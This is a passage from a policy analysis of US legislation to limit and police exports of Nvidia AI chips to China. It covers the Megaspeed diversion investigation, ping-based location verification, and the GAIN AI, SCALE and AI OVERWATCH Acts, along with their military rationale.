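Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. When Nvidia counted the processors at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is the main reason to suspect that chips were diverted to China. The gap doesn't prove this, since some of the missing processors could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

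In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that the US government is investigating possible export violations. According to the statement, Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia faced charges as of November 11.

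The case became a scandal in November 2026, partly because of reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. On December 1, House members questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia hadn't known. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that Commerce sent to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company and when.

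Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

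Huang's admission matters because Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to play down smuggling. But the admission was general, and did not establish how many chips went to China, whether Megaspeed sent any of them, or whether anyone at Nvidia knew. At the hearing, Warren alleged that Huang had lied to the public and to investors.

### What the bill requires

The version that Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 covers the AI chips in category 3A090, computers that contain them, and close equivalents. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require every covered product to have a location verification mechanism before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical.

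Within the same 180 days, license holders would have to start telling BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that someone other than the approved user had it, or that anyone had tampered with it or tried to fake its location.

Commerce and the Defense Department would then have a year to study further mechanisms. The bill's list includes ways to check what a chip is computing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years. It could also keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip.

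The House version changed considerably before the committee vote. By July 2025, a draft listed audits and company certifications among the acceptable mechanisms. A late August draft extended the deadline to one year but still required a mechanism that permitted location verification. The text that House Foreign Affairs approved in March 2026 dropped that requirement. Exporters would need a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern," and Commerce would choose which mechanisms qualify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

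| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report to Congress within 210 days |
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Acceptable methods | Any that verify location | Audits, attestations, pings or others that Commerce accepts | Same as March |
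| When to report | On credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Whenever a check fails to rule out diversion, including evidence of tampering | Commerce may require reports, on the same trigger as March |
| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require them | Same as March |

The March text is weaker in most respects, but its reporting rule is stronger in one way. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter that heard of no problem had nothing to report. The March text also makes a check that fails to clear a chip grounds for a report to BIS, once the owner has had reasonable time to fix a fault. Exporters therefore have less to gain from not looking for problems.

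The change from "location" to "destination of concern" is easier to overlook. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce names. The May 2025 text also required a report if a chip had gone to the wrong user, wherever that user was. The reporting clause that Rehman quotes from the March text refers to destinations. If an approved company in Malaysia handed its servers to an unapproved one in the same country, the check could show no problem.

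How much the longer deadlines matter depends partly on when one expects AGI. Rehman, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, calculates that improved mechanisms might not be mandatory until four years after enactment and asks Commerce to move much faster. For someone worried about the PLA's modernization over several decades, waiting an extra six months for the first checks is a modest loss. The optional audits would be a bigger problem, because they could weaken enforcement as long as the law is in force.

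BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out the act, which would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office also expects BIS to deny more licenses. Its estimate doesn't include what exporters would spend to meet new license conditions, because federal law doesn't count those conditions as private-sector mandates.

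### How a ping can locate a chip

Ping-based verification is the most technical of the options, and the only one that could continually check large numbers of chips without sending anyone to inspect them. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
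2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server uses a matching public key to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, v is the signal's highest possible speed, and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by 2 because the signal travels to the chip and back.

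Suppose a server in Singapore pings a chip and receives a signed reply 12 milliseconds later. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 300 × 12 / 2 = 1,800 km away. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. It could still be in Malaysia, much of Indonesia or southern Vietnam, and the ping alone doesn't show which.

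The chip is probably closer than 1,800 km. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit to 1,200 km. Cables also rarely run straight, and the chip takes some time to compute the signature. A cautious inspector would still use the full speed of light, since a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio. The delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so they cannot make a distant chip appear nearby.

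Slow replies can cause false alarms, though. If congestion slows the reply to 40 milliseconds, the limit grows to 6,000 km, a radius that includes most of China. The test then can't rule out that the chip is in China, but this isn't evidence that it is there. To reduce false alarms, the server can repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest reply.

The landmarks also have to be in the right places. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need to get a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say the method is precise to around 50 miles (80 km). Achieving that with a single landmark would require a reply in about half a millisecond, which is only possible if the landmark is very close to the data center. Ruling out China usually requires much less precision.

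### What a location check misses

A Chinese company can use a chip remotely even when the chip is where its license says it should be. According to Hendrix, Scott told the December 3 hearing about reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Pinging those chips to check their location would not reveal this use. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses part of the problem, but it relies on what exporters know about a data center's customers. Epoch's smuggling estimates exclude remote use, so they understate how much American computing power Chinese companies can access.

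The check also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Forwarding the server's message to a chip in Shenzhen wouldn't help a smuggler, because the extra distance would show up as delay. But if the smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign the replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The system's security therefore depends on how hard it is to extract the key from an Nvidia chip when the attacker physically has the chip and may have a government's help.

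A chip that is offline can't reply. Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for good security reasons, and the bill's other options, audits and attestations, are partly meant for them. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet and run it on a private network. Under the March text, the chip's failure to reply would lead to a report to BIS, which might help investigators find the seller and stop the next shipment, but the chip would keep working.

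The bill would also do little about chips already in China. Its requirements apply when somebody exports or transfers a chip, and the owners of smuggled chips have no reason to install an update that reports the chips' location.

### Objections and replies

Security experts have objected that a tracking mechanism could give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued against the original text, warning that hackers who found a flaw could locate chips in sensitive American systems or even disable them. The center was especially worried about the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which it saw as a path to a kill switch. It compared the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. An AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw in the Clipper chip a year later.

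The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches, and that a software update could add location checks to the secure channels Nvidia already uses to confirm that a chip is genuine. The software would not need access to what a chip was computing. This answers much of the objection, but the legal claim goes too far. Under the June amendment, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs changes to hardware. This keeps Commerce from treating the bill as an order to require either one, but does not ban them.

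Foster has also said he plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require operators to have a license to run advanced chips and would prevent a chip from connecting until somebody had verified it. It is therefore reasonable to fear that location checks will lead to more intrusive controls, though that is more an argument against next year's bill than against the Chip Security Act.

Industry groups have questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, said the group could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to have experts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate the options before requiring any of them.

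In November, however, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia belongs to the association that called the mechanisms potentially infeasible.

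Other evidence supports Foster's account, which is weak on its own because he is a sponsor of the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests to confirm what he said. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop," and reports that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

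The industry has a point about scale. A prototype that works for a cooperative owner may not withstand a hostile one, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that methods based on signal delay are often unreliable for finding a precise location. The physics is sound for the simpler task of telling whether a chip is in Singapore or China. The security of the keys, the number of landmarks and the volume of false alarms remain uncertain, which is a reason to test during the one-year period rather than wait for the tests to finish before acting.

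The industry is also divided. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders supporting the bill, arguing that better verification would lead to more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

The last objection comes from people who want stricter enforcement. The March text lists "periodic" audits as an acceptable mechanism, and that word doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that a company with advance notice could move chips or hide evidence before the auditors arrive. The alleged use of dummy servers suggests that smugglers already prepare for inspections. Auditors who only count boxes and read labels might miss the deception, but they would be much harder to fool if they asked each server for a signed reply.

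Cotton and his fellow sponsors conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof," according to the Office of Sen. Tom Cotton. The best reply to Rehman is that Commerce would write the detailed rules and could require random audits or combine them with pings. Under the June amendment, it could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so that a new cloud firm in a smuggling hub faced stricter checks than Microsoft. But a department that preferred to keep exports moving could accept scheduled audits everywhere and still comply with the law.

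### What the bill adds to the military argument

When the House committee approved the bill, Mast said that the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill would help prevent that where chips have to be smuggled to reach China. If Epoch's median estimate is about right, cutting off smuggling would remove one of China's largest sources of AI chips, leaving fewer for the PLA and everyone else in the country.

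The bill does much less about chips that enter China legally, such as licensed H200s. An H200 at its approved buyer in Shanghai would respond to a ping the same way whether it was running a shopping app or a program for the navy. The bill's audits are no better suited to detecting military use, since their purpose is to confirm that the chips are still there.

Better enforcement is also only as useful as the export limit it enforces. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. That is evidence that smuggling helps a leading Chinese AI company, but not that it helps the PLA.

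Huizenga's June amendment would require the Defense Department to report every year on how the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. The first report would be due within 180 days of enactment, about six months before the location checks would have to begin.

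## The GAIN AI Act and later bills: limiting legal sales

The Chip Security Act would help enforce a limit on chip sales to China, but it wouldn't set one. Lawmakers have proposed three ways to set a limit by law. The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers first claim on the chips. The SCALE Act would tie exports to the quality of the chips China makes. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the best chips and make the Commerce Department justify other sales to Congress.

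### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

A right of first refusal lets one buyer step in and take goods on the terms that a seller has already agreed with another. Banks and Warren built the GAIN AI Act around such a right. Under the amendment they filed in September 2025, printed in the Congressional Record, a company that wanted a license to sell advanced AI chips to China would have to take these steps:

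1. Publish a notice of the planned sale, with the price and quantity, where American buyers can see it. Commerce would set up an online portal for this.
2. Give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. Several small buyers could combine their requests.
3. Give those buyers preference over the Chinese customer.
4. Certify that it has done all this and that no American is waiting for the same chip or a comparable one. It must also certify that it can't foresee the sale causing such a backlog or reducing production for Americans, and that it isn't offering foreign buyers better terms.

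Commerce would have to deny any application without the certification. Even with a complete certification, Commerce could still refuse a license under its other rules.

Nvidia's H20 shows why the amendment has a memory threshold as well as processing thresholds. According to widely reported specifications, the chip performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The amendment uses the lower processing thresholds in category 3A090, and the H20 falls just short of them. Its TPP is under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is under the 3.2 required for slower chips. But the amendment also covers any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20's is about 4,000.

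Suppose Nvidia agrees to sell 10,000 H20s to an online retailer in Shanghai for $12,000 each. Nvidia publishes the terms, and over the next three weeks an American startup asks for 1,500 chips and a university asks for 500. Nvidia sells them those 2,000 and can then apply for a license to send the other 8,000 to Shanghai. In practice, American buyers might request even fewer, since Nvidia designed the H20 for China and its American customers can buy much faster chips.

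The promise about backlogs is more of a problem for Nvidia, because the amendment doesn't define a "comparable" chip. The H20 derives from the H100 and is about as good at running models. If the H100 counts as comparable, one American company waiting for H100s could block the sale. If only chips of similar speed count, the certification is a formality, because hardly any American company is waiting for one. Commerce would have 90 days to write regulations on how to judge a backlog, and those regulations could bring the statute close to a ban or leave it with almost no effect.

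The promise about production capacity would have mattered more for the B30A, a chip Nvidia was developing for China when the Senate voted. According to MacKenzie, the B30A was more powerful than both the H20 and the H100. It also belonged to the Blackwell generation, which American AI companies were ordering at the time, so making it for China could have used factory capacity that those companies wanted.

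### How the act failed in 2025

On October 9, 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, which included the GAIN AI Act. Leaders had put the act in the manager's package, a bundle of amendments they consider noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted it. The law firm Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips* lists the same main certifications in the version that passed, including the right of first refusal and the absence of a backlog.

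The House defense bill had no such provision. On October 31 Moolenaar introduced a House version of the GAIN AI Act, which would restrict sales to companies from arms-embargoed countries if American demand was unmet, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*. The September amendment's certification applied to exports to particular countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could have avoided it. A separate text from the Senate Banking Committee fixed this weakness by also covering any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern.

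Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act and Microsoft supported it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. The White House also resisted it, according to an article from The Hill reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). The Armed Services committees left the act out of the text they negotiated. They released that text on December 7, and the House passed it three days later, according to O'Connor of the Taiwan Security Monitor.

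Senator Jim Banks's office claims in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the January 2026 rule on the H200 incorporated the GAIN AI Act's "core principles." This is partly true. Like the act, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule protects American orders and factory capacity, but it leaves out the public notice and the right of first refusal. More importantly, the rule made sales easier. Banks had wanted supply conditions as an additional barrier to exports, but the administration adopted them as the terms on which it would reopen the Chinese market.

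### The economic objections

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) makes perhaps the fullest case against the act. It mainly argues that a right of first refusal damages the market even when nobody uses it. A Chinese company that might lose its chips at the last minute has a reason to offer less for them or buy elsewhere. Publishing the terms also lets foreign chipmakers see what Nvidia charges and undercut it.

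The sponsors accept the first of these drawbacks. Moolenaar said his bill would guarantee that "no American company is ever put behind a foreign adversary buyer," and he presumably thinks this is worth making Nvidia seem less reliable to Chinese customers. That doesn't address the complaint about disclosure, but a closed portal might. The September amendment requires only that the notice be accessible to Americans, so Commerce could try to limit access to verified American buyers, although a determined competitor could probably still learn the prices. The separate Senate text calls for "a public notice," which seems to rule out a closed portal.

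Brookings also objects to the vague language on backlogs. In the version it examined, a seller would certify that it "cannot reasonably foresee" a backlog in the 12 months after the sale, with backlogs judged against "commercially standard" delivery times. Chip companies rely on outside factories, so a delay might not be their fault, but a regulator could easily decide afterward that they should have foreseen it. This criticism is fair, though the September wording was worse because it had no time limit and omitted "reasonably."

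Another argument against the act is that American companies are short of electricity rather than chips. Brookings quotes Amazon's chief executive, who said that power might be the bottleneck, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, who said her company had been short of space or power. If they are right, the act solves a minor problem, but it would also do less harm than Brookings fears. A company that can't power more chips has little reason to claim those meant for Chinese buyers, so few sales would fall through. But Amazon and Microsoft are two of the largest buyers in the world, and a startup may have more trouble getting chips. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* lists unequal access, along with limited supply, among the problems the act was meant to solve. Microsoft itself supported the act.

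CSIS objects that the act would bring back key features of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which is partly fair. The September amendment would require a license to export advanced chips to any country outside three groups on the government's list, which goes well beyond China. But it lacks the caps on computing power that were central to the Diffusion Rule. The certification also applies only to countries under an arms embargo and to "countries of concern," defined as those that US intelligence believes host or intend to host a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, might be one.

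That definition is the amendment's only operative provision that concerns the military. The certification doesn't depend on who the Chinese buyer is or why it wants the chips. A sale to a PLA supplier could meet the supply conditions as easily as a sale to an online retailer. The existing ban on military use would have to stop it, because the act's clause about the most powerful chips is nonbinding.

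The act would also be strictest during a shortage, when it would affect China's total supply least. American buyers would take the chips, but Nvidia would have had few to spare for China anyway. In a glut, no Americans would be waiting, and Nvidia could sell China as many chips as Commerce would license. This rule is sensible if the problem is that American customers are losing out to Chinese ones, but not if the danger is that China's armed forces will use the chips, because that danger doesn't shrink when American demand falls. A supporter might reply that the shortage could last for years and that only the supply argument could get a near-ban through the Senate. That may be good politics, but the near-ban would last only as long as the shortage.

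### The SCALE Act: a ceiling that moves with China's own chips

In August 2025, when the administration was reopening sales of the H20, Moolenaar proposed a different kind of limit that would hold China's aggregate compute to 10 percent of the American total. In April 2026 he introduced the SCALE Act in the House, which would lower that figure to 5 percent and separately cap the power of each chip.

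The ceiling on each chip depends on what China can mass-produce:

highest permitted performance = 1.10 × performance of China's best qualifying chip

Commerce could set the ceiling lower than the 1.10 maximum. To qualify, a chip must have a designer from China or another country of concern, be made in China, and be in sustained production at a volume that could meet at least 25 percent of the annual demand for AI hardware among buyers from those countries. These criteria exclude prototypes and Chinese designs made in Taiwan. Commerce would publish its first measurements within 180 days of enactment, set the ceiling within a year and reset it at least annually.

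Suppose these buyers want 2 million AI chips a year, so that a Chinese chip has to reach 500,000 to qualify. With invented production figures, the ceiling could move like this:

| Year | Chinese production | Best qualifying TPP | Ceiling | Could Nvidia sell the H200 (about 15,800)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 chips with a TPP of 6,000; 200,000 with a TPP of 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,600 | No |
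| 2 | 600,000 chips with a TPP of 12,000 | 12,000 | 13,200 | No |
| 3 | 500,000 chips with a TPP of 15,000 | 15,000 | 16,500 | Yes, if total computing power allows |

China would need to mass-produce a chip with a TPP of about 14,400 before the ceiling reached the H200. In year 1, the faster Chinese chip already exists, but in numbers too small to count toward the ceiling. The mass-production requirement protects against a showpiece chip made mainly to raise the ceiling.

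Besides TPP, the act lists the speed of links between chips and the capacity and bandwidth of memory, and the text suggests that the ceiling applies to each. If the best qualifying Chinese chip had a memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, the ceiling would be 3,300, and Nvidia could not sell the H20 even though its TPP is far below 13,200.

A chip can also stop qualifying because demand rises. If Chinese buyers wanted 3 million chips in year 2, the production threshold would rise to 750,000, and the chip with a TPP of 12,000 would no longer qualify even if China made as many as before. When no Chinese chip qualifies, the act requires a policy of denying every application. But another clause forbids lowering the ceiling from one year to the next unless Commerce identifies a specific national security threat. The act doesn't specify which clause would prevail.

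The 10 percent margin serves a commercial purpose as much as a strategic one. A chip slightly better than the local product could take customers from Huawei and other Chinese designers, which fits the act's stated policy of crowding American hardware into adversaries' markets. It would also give Chinese users only slightly more power per chip than they could get from a domestic supplier. One objection is that the ceiling rewards China for its progress, since each better domestic chip brings access to a better American one. Moolenaar's best answer is that once China makes nearly the same chip in volume, keeping the American version out mainly guarantees sales for Huawei.

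The limit on total computing power works in the opposite direction. Commerce would presumptively deny a license for any sale that would push the total for "adversary" countries above 5 percent of the U.S. total. The adversary total covers China and several other countries, and it counts domestic chips, imports, and foreign chips that their companies use remotely. A better Chinese chip raises the ceiling on what Nvidia may sell, but if Chinese factories make more chips, there is less room for imports under the 5 percent limit. The two provisions can therefore conflict, because American companies would have to sell a lot of chips in China to crowd Huawei out of its home market, and the limit might prevent those sales.

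China may already be over the limit. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The United States would need at least 40 million for China to be within a 5 percent limit, or 20 million under Moolenaar's original 10 percent. Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba, has said that the American advantage in compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude," according to FDD Action (2026). If he meant the two countries as a whole, China would have between 1 and 10 percent of the American total, so a 5 percent limit could either block all sales or leave room for many more.

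Commerce would have to measure this share reliably enough to defend its decisions. That would be hard, because the number of smuggled chips is very uncertain and the total also depends on rented computing power abroad. The limit on individual chips is easier to administer, since engineers can test a Chinese chip.

Both limits are relative, comparing China's chips with American chips or its total computing capacity with the American total. If American capacity grew fast enough, China could build up a large amount of computing power without breaching the 5 percent limit. A lawmaker who wants the United States to stay ahead in AI could reasonably accept that. The military case for the limit depends on the PLA's needs growing along with the American total, and the act gives no reason to think they do. The requirement that exporters rule out certain military uses largely repeats a condition in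 the H200 rule.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act: a ban and a review

The AI OVERWATCH Act focuses more on military use. On April 30, 2026, Banks introduced a Senate version of Mast's bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Cotton and Warren. The bill divides advanced chips into two classes.

"Restricted" chips are the most powerful, and Commerce would have to deny every license to sell them to a company from a country of concern. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, as with Nvidia's Blackwell data center chips, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. As in the existing rules, the density test keeps Nvidia from avoiding the limit by selling smaller chips. The H200, with a density of about 19, is just outside the ban.

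The class also includes data center chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, if they meet the processing thresholds in the existing rules. Those thresholds are much lower, at a TPP of 4,800, or less for denser chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China the H200 with a license but could not sell it a new chip with half the processing power. This would largely end Nvidia's practice of answering each new rule with a chip just below the limit. However, the ban on new chips doesn't depend on memory, so a successor to the H20 with modest processing power and very fast memory would face only the review.

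That review would apply to "covered" chips, such as the H20 and H200. At least 30 days before approving a license, Commerce would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application, the buyer's name, the number of chips and the license conditions. The period would be 60 days for applications submitted between July 10 and September 7, so that Commerce couldn't clear a sale during the summer recess. Commerce could not issue blanket licenses covering many buyers.

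Commerce's certification about military and surveillance use would require "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" and would cover the buyer's past and future conduct, including indirect support. Taken literally, this standard would be almost impossible for a large Chinese technology company to meet, because Chinese law can oblige companies to help the security services and a cloud provider can't know everything its customers do. The certification would also fail if the US government had any information that the buyer had supported military or surveillance work. A strict official could block nearly every sale, while a lenient one could sign the certification after adding some conditions to the license. Commerce would have to submit its analysis, which would at least make a careless certification easier to challenge.

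Congress would have difficulty blocking a license. The Senate version creates no special procedure for this, so both chambers would have to pass an ordinary law within 30 days, and the president could veto it. The review would work mainly by delaying sales and embarrassing companies, which might prefer not to explain a large order for a doubtful customer to Banks and Warren.

Three other provisions get less attention:

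- Every existing license for a covered chip would end on the day the act became law.
- Commerce would have to reject new applications within one business day until it had given Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and another 14 days had passed. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so a department that wanted to resume sales could do so quickly by finishing it.
- "Trusted" American companies could send chips to their own data centers in most other countries without a license if they met security standards and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. This would relax controls on American cloud companies and may help explain the act's broad appeal.

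The version that lawmakers want to put in the defense bill is weaker than the April text in at least one respect, because the April text's ban has no end date. The House committee's ban would last two years, and the version that reached the Senate defense bill cut this to 18 months, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*Tech*, 2026). If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the ban could end in mid-2028.

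The military certification may also have become weaker. Banks's July summary of the act describes a promise that exports will not violate "existing end user or use controls" or give unauthorized parties remote access. Existing controls prohibit sales for military use, but the April text would also have covered indirect support and surveillance. If the summary is accurate, the negotiated version takes much of its military test from existing rules. Banks's military rhetoric had nevertheless become stronger. In the same statement, he said that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority."

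The expiration date doesn't fit the military argument well. If Blackwell chips would help the PLA in 2027, they would probably still help it in 2029, unless Chinese companies have caught up by then. An 18-month ban makes more sense as a compromise with people who want to sell the chips, or as a way to make Congress reconsider the limit when the technology has changed.

### How the three designs treat the same sale

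The table compares the bills by applying each to the same license application. It uses the September 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act, the SCALE Act as Moolenaar introduced it and the April 2026 Senate text of the AI OVERWATCH Act. "Possible" means that the bill leaves the decision to Commerce. The table assumes that the buyer is in Shanghai, that China's best qualifying chip has a TPP of 12,000 and faster memory than the H20, that China is below the 5 percent limit, and that Commerce has already submitted its strategy under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

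| Proposed sale | GAIN AI Act | SCALE Act | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s for an online retailer; no Americans waiting | Possible | Possible | Possible after review |
| H200s for the same retailer; Americans waiting for H200s | No | No | Unlikely, because of its supply certification |
| H200s for a company that supplies the PLA; no Americans waiting | Possible, unless other rules prevent it | No, because of the chip's power | No, if the US government knows about the PLA work |
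| Blackwell chips for the retailer; no Americans waiting | Possible, unless other rules prevent it | No | No |

Only the AI OVERWATCH Act would treat the retailer and the military supplier differently because of the military work alone, as one would expect of a bill based on fear of the PLA. Its supply certification comes from the same concern as the GAIN AI Act, and its ban on the most powerful chips regardless of the buyer could serve either a military purpose or American leadership in AI. A strict ban can be a reasonable military measure if officials can't tell which Chinese companies work with the PLA, since a retailer in Shanghai might rent its chips to a military laboratory or resell them. But then the certification in the same act is of little use, because it depends on officials knowing which companies work with the PLA.

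### The 2027 defense bill

Lawmakers want three chip measures in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

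The MATCH Act addresses a weakness in all limits on chip sales. A Chinese company that can't buy an H200 has more reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei can meet that demand only if its suppliers have the equipment to make enough good chips. Limits on equipment could slow that production. They would also cost allies money. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

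The three measures entered the Senate's defense bill in July 2026 through a manager's amendment, as the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier. That week Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had passed one.

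The Megaspeed scandal gave the measures new momentum in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress," according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were also pushing a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would help Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports the remote access language in the current package's AI OVERWATCH Act.

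Faisal reported that Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott first signaled his support on December 3. At the hearing with Jensen Huang shortly afterward, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act, and asked Huang why he now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

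Nvidia has less to lose from the package than it did in 2025. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s there under license, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the country last quarter. The administration doesn't currently allow Blackwell sales to China, so the ban's main immediate effect would be to prevent it from allowing them for 18 months. That is a substantial gain for supporters who remember how quickly the administration reversed itself on the H20.

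As of December 6, 2026, the committees had not released the final text of the defense bill, and President Trump had not said publicly whether he would accept the chip measures. The sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act present it as a way to write Trump's own policy into law, which makes it harder for him to object. But the act would also stop him from using Blackwell sales in negotiations with China, and the White House could still press Congress to change the defense bill until the vote on the final text. In 2025, negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act after it had passed the Senate.

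## How AI chips serve the Chinese military

The sponsors' military argument assumes that American AI chips make the PLA stronger. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. A Chinese buyer gets hold of the chips. The buyer could be a military unit, a university, a defense supplier or a commercial AI company.
2. The buyer trains a model on them, or runs one.
3. A military unit uses the model for a task, such as finding ships in satellite images.
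4. The unit does the task so much better or faster that it would matter in a war.

There is plenty of public evidence that the PLA wants the chips, a fair amount that it is trying out Chinese models trained on them, and almost none about their effect in combat.

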